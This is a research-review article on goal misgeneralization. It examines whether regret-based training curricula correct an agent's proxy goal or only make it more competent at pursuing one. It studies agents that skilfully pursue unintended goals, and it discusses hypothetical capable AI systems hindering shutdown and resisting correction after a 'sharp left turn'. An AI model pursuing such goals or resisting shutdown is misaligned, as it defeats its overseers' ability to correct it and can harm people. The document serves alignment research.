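# Whether failure-targeted curricula make agents more competent pursuers of proxy goals

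## Proxy goals and curricula that seek out failures

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent, when placed in new situations, stays capable but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more of them. The designers choose a reward to encourage the goal they have in mind, the intended goal. Goal misgeneralization can occur when another goal, a proxy goal, calls for nearly the same behaviour during training, because the reward then hardly distinguishes the two.

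Some training methods keep shifting towards situations that the agent currently handles badly. If the agent has already learnt a proxy goal, such a failure-targeted curriculum might correct the goal, or it might leave the goal unchanged and mostly make the agent better at pursuing it.

The best-known example of a proxy goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which adapted a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent sees the screen as pixels, starts on the left, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents became good at the game after 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable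 places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

Both "go right" and "go to the wall" fit this behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept running through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The coin still had some influence, since agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

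The 100,000 training levels had different obstacles, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. Varying the obstacles trains agents to run and jump but gives them no information about the coin. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably.

### Losing the skill, or keeping it and losing the goal

An agent in a new situation may lose its skill and get stuck, wander or die. The CoinRun agents kept their skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed both failures in one agent. In a simulated 3D world, the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting a correct sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order,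 and the agent learns to follow it.

When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that always takes a wrong order, the agent followed it around all the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward, even though it could observe its own past reward. The second failure was worse, because an agent that stands still or moves at random in that world usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the wrong partner ended with a heavily negative score. This is the main reason to think a capable agent with a wrong goal is more dangerous than an incapable one. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence causes accidents, but an agent that keeps its skills can steer into arbitrarily bad states.

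Neither example involved a faulty reward. The reward came only from the coin in CoinRun and only from correct spheres in the sphere world. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization, where the agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on, from reward misspecification, where the agent scores well on that reward but the designers dislike the result.

"Goal" here describes behaviour. An agent pursues the corner of a maze if its movements make good sense as an attempt to reach the corner, whatever goes on inside it. Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path an agent traces in the new situation. One is a mixture of goal-seeking agents, each with its own reward function, and the other is a mixture of "devices", simple rules that map an observation to a move. If the mixture of agents explains the path better and the intended reward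 is still low, the failure counts as a failure of goal.

In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former square was produced by an agent, and about 0.07 for a path of random moves. However, the test requires a sensible prior over possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. Suppose the coin sits on a ledge that the CoinRun agent cannot climb to, and the agent runs right instead. This is a failure of goal under the looser definition but a failure of skill under the stricter one. Any claim that training has "fixed the goal" is ambiguous in the same way, because an agent that learns to climb will also collect more coins.

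### Levels, return and regret

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built 13-by-13 grid mazes with randomly placed walls, in which a mouse moves one square at a time. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the episode ends when it does or after 128 steps. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner.

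A *level* is one particular configuration of the environment: here a wall layout, a starting square for the mouse and a place for the cheese. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, 0.999 in this experiment, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on its dth step gets a return of 0.999^(d−1). *Regret* is the best return achievable on the level minus the return the agent gets there. With θ for the level, π for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and V for expected return:

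Regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose the cheese is ten steps away, somewhere other than the corner. The best possible return is 0.999^9, or about 0.991. A mouse that takes a roundabout route of 30 steps gets about 0.971, so its regret is about 0.02. A mouse that goes to the empty corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is 0.991. A mouse that gets stuck in a dead end has the same regret. Regret is therefore very high when a mouse pursues the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is the problem. If walls seal off the cheese, no policy can earn anything, so every mouse has zero regret.

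The proxy goal in this maze is "go to the top-left corner". As a reward function, it would give 1 for the mouse's first arrival there, though the researchers never trained on that reward. A *distinguishing level* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal can earn less intended reward than pursuing the intended goal. Most levels with the cheese away from the corner qualify. The loss varies because the proxy goal does not specify what the mouse does after reaching the corner. A mouse could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and then fetch the cheese, losing little intended reward to the short delay. Another could pursue it just as perfectly but sit in the corner until time runs out, losing much more.

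When the cheese is in the corner, the quickest route to the cheese is also the quickest route to the corner. Such a level gives no training signal against the proxy goal of reaching the corner, however hard the maze is to navigate.

### Training on random levels

The usual baseline is *domain randomization*, training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. The name comes from robotics. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random textures, on the theory that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

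Each round of training draws a fresh batch of mazes from a fixed mixture, runs the mouse in them and updates its policy on the results. If one maze in a thousand is distinguishing and a batch holds 256 mazes, as in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a distinguishing maze turns up about once every four batches, no matter how badly the mouse does in such mazes.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) argued that domain randomization is a poor way to build skill. Blocks scattered at random seldom form a realistic maze, so the agent gets little practice with long corridors and dead ends, and the difficulty does not rise as the agent improves. They proposed unsupervised environment design, in which designers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm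 chooses levels to suit the agent's current abilities.

### Training where the agent falls short

An obvious way to choose levels is to pick those where the agent's return is lowest. This goes wrong quickly, because the lowest returns come from impossible mazes, and an agent learns nothing from a maze with no way through. Dennis and colleagues chose levels by regret instead, which is zero when a level is impossible. The principle comes from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to judge choices by their worst-case regret. Training becomes a game in which a teacher picks levels to maximize the agent's regret and the agent learns to reduce it:

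min over policies π of max over levels θ of Regret(π, θ)

If the game reaches an equilibrium, and every success gets a clearly higher reward than any failure, the agent can solve every solvable level. Real training runs are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Their own method trained a level-generating program alongside the agent, which proved hard to do well. A simpler approach stores levels and replays them. In *robust prioritized level replay*, from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, each turn of the loop does one of two things, chosen at random:

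- **Score a new level.** The program generates a random level, runs the agent on it without updating the policy, and estimates the regret. If the estimate is high enough, the level enters a store of fixed size and displaces one with a lower score.
- **Train on a stored level.** The program draws a level from the store, runs the agent on it, updates the policy on the outcome and revises the level's score.

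A stored level is more likely to come up again if its score is high or old. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that age matters because an old score describes an earlier version of the agent. Once the agent masters a level, its regret there falls and the level drops out of the store, so the training set keeps shifting towards levels the agent still does badly on. The agent also runs on new levels but does not learn from them. Jiang and colleagues proved that updating on random levels as well can leave the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium above the best achievable, by an amount that grows with the share of random levels.

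When the generator produces a rare maze with the cheese away from the corner, the mouse runs to the corner anyway, and the curriculum stores the maze with a high score. It then replays the maze repeatedly until the mouse does better, whereas the generator alone would produce such a maze once in a thousand draws. But replay can only repeat what the generator produces, so if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, there are no such mazes to store.

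*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds a step to this loop. After training the agent on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to the level, such as adding or removing walls. It runs the agent on the edited version without updating the policy, and stores that version too if its estimated regret is high. The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that one hard level leads to others like it. Starting from empty rooms, it produces elaborate mazes.

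How much ACCEL can do about a proxy goal depends on which edits the designers allow. With edits that only toggle walls and move the mouse's starting square, ACCEL can make more distinguishing levels from one it already has. To make one from a maze with the cheese in the corner, it needs edits that move the cheese.

The regret estimate is a weak point of both methods. Calculating true regret requires the best achievable return, which is unknown in complex environments, so programs use a measurable substitute, such as the agent's highest return so far on the level minus its current average. If a mouse has always gone to the corner, both of these returns are zero on a distinguishing level, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is close to 1. The level gets a high score only if the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by chance.

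In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates of regret in a simulated robot-navigation task. The estimates tracked the agent's success rate on a level more closely than they tracked regret, and much of the training went to levels the agent had already mastered. These curricula aim to target the agent's failures, but they do so only roughly.

### What the methods were for

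These curricula were designed to speed up learning and make skills more robust. Dennis and colleagues wanted agents that cope with unfamiliar environments without further training, and Parker-Holder and colleagues wanted generally capable agents from fewer training steps. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) states a similar aim of better generalization and performance in unseen environments. ACCEL agents solved nearly all of the unfamiliar mazes designed by people, while agents trained with replay alone solved under 80%. But ACCEL moved the goal square from level to level, so "go to the corner" would have been a poor proxy, and the gain is little evidence of what happens when a good proxy is available.

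Even the gain in skill is less certain than it once looked. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, counting a run as a success if the robot walked far enough without falling. One of their controls involved no targeting whatever: it drew random terrain and shrank it to a tenth of its full difficulty. These are the success rates for one of the robots, the Unitree Go1:

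| Training method | Random terrain, quarter difficulty | Unfamiliar structured terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Domain randomization, easy levels only | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |

Both failure-targeted methods, ACCEL and replay, beat plain domain randomization here. Training on easy levels alone did better than either method on random terrain, but on unfamiliar terrain ACCEL beat this easy-level control and replay matched it. Some of the apparent benefit of seeking out failures may therefore come from starting with easy levels, as ACCEL does. An experiment on proxy goals that compares ACCEL only with plain domain randomization can't separate these two effects.

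The goal an agent learns matters as well as its skill. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether regret-seeking curricula affect which goal an agent pursues, and the results were encouraging but incomplete. An agent's goal in new situations is still hard to predict from its training history, even in the toy environments of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

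More training of this kind could affect an agent that begins with a proxy goal in three ways. It may improve the agent's skill without changing its goal, producing a mouse that reaches the corner of ever harder mazes and still ignores the cheese. It may correct the goal, because the mouse keeps generating regret for as long as it ignores the cheese. Or it may change both at different rates. The mouse might become an excellent navigator early on and turn to the cheese only much later, in which case the outcome would depend heavily on when training stops and how much of the proxy goal remains then.

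## The worry that better training makes a wrong goal more harmful

A simulated mouse that gets steadily better at reaching an empty corner instead of the cheese does no real harm. Several researchers argue that the same kind of improvement could be dangerous in more capable systems, and that training which builds skill without correcting the goal could be worse than no extra training.

### Why a confused system may be safer

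Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed dividing robustness, or how well a system keeps working in new situations, into two quantities, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". People usually treat robustness as a single quantity, so any gain looks like progress, and losing the skill looks the same as losing the goal because both lead to a bad score on the intended reward. Under Mikulik's proposal, a gain in capabilities is good only if alignment keeps up with it.

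Mikulik concluded that we may prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. For example, an agent might hinder people who try to shut it down if its skills extend to that situation. A confused agent is much less likely to succeed in hindering them.

Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities. A reader of the essay argued that two scales are no better than one if nobody can separate an agent's behaviour into a planning ability and a goal. Another reader replied that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate them, but that people have other information and can run experiments, such as retraining the system a little to see what changes. This second reader also expected capability failures to fade and alignment failures to get worse as systems grow.

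Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence, and point out that reducing one can worsen the other. For example, researchers who worry about misinformation want language models to make fewer things up, but those who worry about AI systems taking control may object to this improvement because it makes the systems more competent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively.

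### Planning well towards the wrong goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one way this could happen. It considers an agent that plans with a learned world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a learned reward model, which predicts how much reward a state will bring. An existing agent called PlaNet works this way. At each step, it generates many possible action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way, and shifts its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals.

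Suppose the mouse in the cheese maze planned like this. The cheese was in the corner throughout training, so the reward model learned to predict a reward at the corner square, whether or not there is cheese on it. At first the world model is poor. In an unfamiliar maze it predicts open floor where there is a wall, so the mouse follows the best-looking plan into a dead end and reaches neither the corner nor the cheese.

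The mouse then trains on harder and harder mazes, all with the cheese in the corner. Training corrects the mistakes its world model makes in these mazes but leaves its reward model unchanged, because the reward model's predictions there are always correct. When the mouse later enters a maze with the cheese somewhere else, it plans an efficient route to the empty corner.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that a better world model would probably reduce capability failures but could increase goal misgeneralization if the reward model is biased. Measures that normally improve generalization might then be useless or harmful.

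In this argument, the reward model stays fixed while the world model improves, but a curriculum can improve the reward model too. One maze with the cheese away from the corner is enough to show that the reward model's prediction at the corner is wrong, and repeated training on such mazes should teach it to predict reward at the cheese instead. Whether extra training makes a wrong goal more harmful therefore depends on which of the agent's mistakes it exposes.

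The argument is also harder to apply to the agents in the CoinRun and cheese experiments. Each agent is a network that turns an observation directly into a move. It has no separate reward model to inspect, and a single update can change both its skill and its goal. Ngo and colleagues think such networks can still learn goals and plans implicitly, though they call the extent of this an open question. In one car-racing experiment they cite, agents learned to predict the outcomes of their actions without being trained to.

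Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who support failure-targeted curricula, share this concern. In the impact statement of their 2025 paper, they cite Ngo and colleagues and warn that techniques which make capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could worsen outcomes. They still recommend regret-based training because they expect it to find levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behavior. Both groups agree that skill alone does not make an agent safe. It remains disputed how reliably a given curriculum also changes the agent's goal.

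### The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the outcome Ngo and colleagues describe as possible will happen by default because capabilities generalize further than alignment.

His main reason is that training teaches general skill more reliably than it teaches the intended goal. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so varied training keeps pulling a system towards general skill. He compares this to an attractor well, a basin that things roll into from many starting points. The same skill would serve almost any objective, and he sees no comparable force pulling the objective towards what the designers want. The cheese mazes have a small version of this asymmetry, since all of them give practice in navigation but few give any reason to care about cheese.

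Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, which gave humans drives such as hunger and sexual desire. When humans became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept following their drives, and invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children. Soares expects something similar when an AI system's skills start to work far outside its training environment, an event he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects that training the system to accept being shut down, for instance, would stop working at that point.

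This is a single historical case, and Soares accepts that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee such problems and adjust their training. Contraception was also hardly available while those drives evolved, so selection had little chance to act on the gap between pleasure and reproduction. A failure-targeted curriculum, by contrast, is designed to find such gaps, but it can find them only in situations the designers can simulate. Soares is concerned about skills that open up situations nobody simulated.

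He also concedes that his view is inconvenient to test, because he thinks most of the advance evidence for it is already available. Another researcher, Beren Millidge, argues the opposite, that alignment is likely to generalize further than capabilities.

### When extra skill does net harm

Some simple arithmetic makes the worry exact. Let the *proxy-pursuit rate*, q, be the share of test episodes on distinguishing levels in which the agent heads for the proxy instead of the intended goal. Let *execution success*, k, be the chance that the agent reaches whatever it is heading for. If k is the same for both goals, then:

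- proxy attainment = q × k
- intended attainment = (1 − q) × k

In the remaining 1 − k of episodes, the agent reaches neither. Here is an invented example in which a curriculum greatly improves the agent's skill and partly corrects its goal:

| | q | k | Reaches the proxy | Reaches the intended goal | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the curriculum | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
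| After the curriculum | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 |

The agent now chooses the proxy much less often, yet it reaches the proxy more often, because it used to get lost on the way. It also reaches the intended goal almost five times as often. A test that recorded only the intended reward would show a large improvement but would not detect that the agent also reaches the proxy more often.

Whether the training helped depends on how bad it is for the agent to reach the proxy. Count reaching the intended goal as 1, reaching neither as 0, and reaching the proxy as −h, so that h is the harm of the proxy relative to the value of the intended goal. The agent's average value per episode is then:

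(1 − q)k − hqk = k[1 − (1 + h)q]

The average value is 0.10 − 0.40h before the curriculum and 0.475 − 0.475h afterwards, where h is the harm of reaching the proxy divided by the benefit of reaching the intended goal. The curriculum raises this average only if h is below 5. When h is 10, the average falls from −3.9 to about −4.3.

Even when the curriculum helps, the trained agent can still do more harm than good. With h at 3, the curriculum improves the average from −1.1 to −0.95, but the designers would do better to leave the agent switched off. The trained agent does more good than harm only if h is below 1.

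The formula also covers the case where training improves skill but leaves the goal unchanged. A higher k then raises the average only if (1 + h)q is less than 1. For an agent that heads for the proxy 80% of the time, h must be below 0.25. Above that level, every gain in skill lowers the average, which fits Mikulik's preference for a confused system. If h is zero, so that pursuing the proxy does no harm beyond missing the goal, extra skill never lowers the average.

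For proxy attainment to fall, q has to shrink by a larger factor than k grows. In the example, skill rose by a factor of 1.9, so q had to fall below 0.8/1.9, or about 0.42. It fell only from 0.8 to 0.5, so proxy attainment rose.

Timing also matters, because if the skill came first, the agent would pass through a stage where k is already 0.95 but q is still 0.8. It would reach the proxy in 76% of episodes at that stage, far more than at the start or the end. For any h above 0.25, this would be the worst of the three points at which to stop training.

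The example simplifies by assuming that k is the same for both goals. A corner is always in the same place, so a mouse may find it more easily than it finds cheese, and practice at finding one may only partly carry over to the other. Holding h constant is a more serious simplification.

### What has to be true for the worry to hold

Extra training makes a wrong goal more harmful only if the goal survives the training, the agent's new skills help it pursue that goal, and achieving it does harm beyond the failure to achieve the intended goal.

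*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a wrong goal can survive training if nothing in training counts against it. Suppose two goals call for the same optimal behaviour in every training situation, but in some new situation everything that is optimal for the second goal is very bad for the first. An agent that skilfully pursues the second goal everywhere is then also optimal for the first throughout training, so a procedure that may return any capable agent with optimal training behaviour may return this one. The proof establishes only that this can happen, not how often, and it no longer applies once training includes a level on which the two goals call for different behaviour.

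Finding such a level may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward on those levels reliably favours the intended goal. They note that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If so, a curriculum that concentrates on them could still teach the wrong goal. Some proxies are also hard to separate from the intended goal, however varied the training levels are. Ngo and colleagues give the example of acquiring resources, which helps with so many real tasks that training might repeatedly reinforce it until it becomes a goal in itself.

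Skill learned in a maze plausibly carries over to a wrong goal, because the same walls stand between the mouse and either destination. This is less clear for language models, whose failures may have no consistent goal behind them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had several models repeatedly attempt the same tasks, including science questions and coding problems. They divided the errors into bias, where a model goes wrong in the same way each time, and variance, where its results are inconsistent. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of future systems to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit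 of a wrong goal.

That would weaken the worry, but the measure doesn't correspond exactly to k. A mouse that never gets lost might go to the corner in half its runs of the same maze and to the cheese in the other half. Half of its squared error would count as variance, even though it competently pursued one of the two goals in every run. Another limitation is that the study used early reasoning models, such as o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much less capable than the systems of late 2026.

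The size of the harm is the most contested condition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that an agent which cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned in the ordinary sense but not to be feared. An argument for catastrophe needs agents with much worse goals, such as goals that give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity. For most small errors in a goal, h might be close to zero.

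Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the harm from a wrong goal becomes very large once an agent is capable enough. They compare two robots, neither of which has any information about what its designers want. One is controlled by an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there harmlessly. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen reward function over states of the world. Its competence would let it rearrange the world into something that people would almost certainly find terrible.

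They then calculate how much information about the designers' true preferences a proxy reward must contain if a highly capable agent is to maximize it safely:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here V is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and v is roughly the value that results from maximizing an arbitrary reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, here coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities V and v. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attainable outcome is p. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. It has to identify a huge number of safe outcomes because any one of them will probably be unattainable.

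The result depends on strong assumptions. Its basic form assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about similar outcomes, though a second theorem allows outcomes within a group to share values. The argument for catastrophe also assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless compared with the world as it is. In a small maze where the mouse can reliably reach any square, p is close to 1, so the same calculation requires only two or three bits. The argument for a large h therefore applies to powerful agents in complicated environments. It also starts from a faulty reward function, whereas the mouse's reward is correct. Alexander Pan and colleagues have run experiments on the separate question of whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more.

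Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting capability, for instance by stopping training early, which is nearly the opposite of using a curriculum to repeatedly find weaknesses and train them away. They prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with little information gives better results than an uninformed policy if the agent's capability is suitably limited. This "Goldilocks' Law" guarantees only that such a proxy and limit exist. It doesn't specify where to set the limit for an agent that has already picked up a proxy goal of its own.

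The harm may also grow with the agent's skill. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date but also likely its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding, its methods are harder for users to follow, and people supervise it less. Anthropic did not believe that the model had any significant coherent misaligned goals, so this is evidence about the consequences of lapses in general, not about proxy goals in particular. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

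Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) put the same idea into a formula in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. If a model misbehaves in a fraction ε of cases and the harm of each case grows by a factor r every year, the expected harm after t years is ε × r^t. If harm per case doubles every year, the rate of misbehaviour has to halve every year to keep the expected harm constant. In the invented example above, if h is 2 before the curriculum, a rise to 2.5 by the end would cancel the whole benefit of the training.

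Maze experiments can measure q and k, but we can learn little about h from them. Measured by reward, a mouse in the empty corner does no more harm than one stuck in a dead end. Shah and colleagues' sphere world is closer to the case Mikulik feared, because pursuing the proxy there made the agent lose reward.

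## The case that seeking out failures corrects the goal

Extra training makes a wrong goal more harmful only if the goal persists through the training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that a proxy goal is unlikely to persist under a curriculum that favors high-regret mazes. A mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret in every maze where it could have reached cheese elsewhere, so the curriculum should keep training it on such mazes until it goes to the cheese. The designers don't need to know that the mouse has a proxy goal, because the search relies only on how badly the mouse does.

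### Average return and worst-case regret

The formal version of the argument compares two standards for judging a trained agent. Domain randomization, like most reinforcement learning, trains for the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels, while regret-based curricula train for the lowest worst-case regret. Training rarely reaches either optimum exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow a tolerance, ε, and ask what kinds of agent fall within it.

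Let V be the expected intended return and Ṽ the expected proxy return, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A level is distinguishing if some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses more than C of the intended return. On all other levels, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the intended goal perfectly. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β the larger share in deployment.

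Their first theorem concerns average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which:

- V(π, training) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′, training) − ε
- Ṽ(π, deployment) = max over π′ of Ṽ(π′, deployment)
- V(π, deployment) < max over π′ of V(π′, deployment) − βC

If distinguishing levels are rare enough, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly on every level and still count as near-optimal in training. In deployment, it then loses more than βC of the intended return.

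Suppose that 0.1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.01. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner and at most 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so its average loss is at most 0.001. That is a tenth of the tolerance, so training could produce this mouse and stop. If the cheese is always away from the corner in deployment, the mouse gets almost nothing.

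The theorem shows that such an agent can pass, but not how often training would produce one. That frequency depends on which goals a network tends to learn first, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately do not model this.

Their second theorem concerns worst-case regret. If the worst-case regret of π is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for every distribution Λ of levels:

V(π, Λ) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′, Λ) − ε

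An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, its regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

The corner-seeking mouse fails this standard if even one maze, however rare, has the cheese 20 steps away and off the route to the corner. Its worst-case regret is then about 0.98, which is 98 times the tolerance. Conversely, a policy that loses at most ε under every possible distribution must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. Any other training method that made agents fully robust would therefore have to arrive at the same set of policies.

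The guarantee limits how much intended reward the agent loses, so a small residual proxy goal can remain. With a tolerance of 0.01, a mouse could still go to the corner and stay there in about one run in a hundred. It could also visit the corner on its way to the cheese whenever the detour added no more than about ten steps. An agent that pursues the proxy in one run in a hundred does more good than harm unless reaching the proxy is at least 99 times as bad as reaching the intended goal is good. That condition is hard to meet in a maze, but it might hold for a powerful system whose proxy goal is catastrophic.

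### What the guarantee depends on

Designers must be able to train the agent on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and the reward on those levels must favour the intended goal. The theorem covers only levels the designers can train on, so it offers no protection if none of them distinguish the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that designers would then need a different kind of method, such as having the agent recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

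The theorem also assumes that the level-choosing program, called the adversary, always finds the levels with the highest regret. If the adversary can miss the highest regret by up to δ, the agent's possible loss grows to ε + δ. The guarantee is still useful when δ is small. But suppose the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner. Against a corner-seeking mouse, δ is then about 0.98, and the mouse's possible loss is 0.99. Since the return can't exceed 1, the guarantee is almost useless.

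The last assumption is that the agent can see the whole level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, because two levels can look the same but require opposite actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal in opposite arms. No policy can get its regret below 1.0 in both, while regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9. A curriculum that always picks the levels with the highest regret therefore keeps returning to the T-shaped mazes, and learning on the ordinary ones stalls even though the agent could still improve there.

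A proxy goal could survive in the same way if the levels that expose it had less regret than some unavoidable failure elsewhere. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows a loss of up to ε + g, where g is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve across all levels, minus the lowest average regret any policy can achieve in deployment. In the T-shaped maze example, g would be about 1.0 for an agent deployed only in ordinary mazes it could solve perfectly, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

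*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes another difficulty, which arises when agents have limited vision. The best policy may then depend on how often each kind of level really occurs, and a curriculum necessarily changes those frequencies. If a mouse cannot see the cheese, and the cheese nearly always lies in the corner, the mouse should look there first, but a curriculum full of exceptions could teach it to look elsewhere. Neither difficulty affects the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose mice see the entire maze.

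### Regret does not reveal why the agent failed

A mouse that stays in the empty corner has the wrong goal and a mouse that gets lost lacks skill, but in a maze with the cheese 20 steps away both have a regret of about 0.98. A curriculum can still correct the goal without distinguishing between these failures. Only the cheese earns a reward, so training on this maze favours going to the cheese, whatever the mouse was doing before.

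The mouse would tend to become skilled before its goal is corrected, and stopping training early is most harmful when improvements come in that order. Early in training, the mouse gets lost even in ordinary mazes, so these compete with the distinguishing mazes for the 4,096 places in the store. Once the mouse can find its way around, it has little regret left in mazes with the cheese in the corner, and the distinguishing mazes stand out for their higher regret.

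A regret-based curriculum can miss a proxy goal that barely reduces the intended reward. Suppose a mouse takes 60 steps to reach the cheese in the same maze. It may have wandered, or it may have gone to the corner first. Either way its regret is only about 0.04, so the curriculum is unlikely to replay the maze. Lowering the discount factor to 0.99 would raise the regret to about 0.27, but this penalizes only the lost time. If visiting the corner caused some other harm, regret on the intended reward would not include it.

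### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the argument in the cheese maze and two similar grid worlds. For each world they wrote one generator of mostly distinguishing levels and one of non-distinguishing levels. They then mixed the two, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
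|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top-left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as open chests |
| Usual training level | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing level | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese and dish apart | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
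| Training runs per setting | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Share at which domain randomization succeeds | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that chooses the dish loses the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses one key to open each chest and earns a reward of 1 for opening it. Keys are worth collecting when there are only three, but when there are ten keys and three chests, a mouse that has come to value keys for their own sake wastes time gathering keys it can't use.

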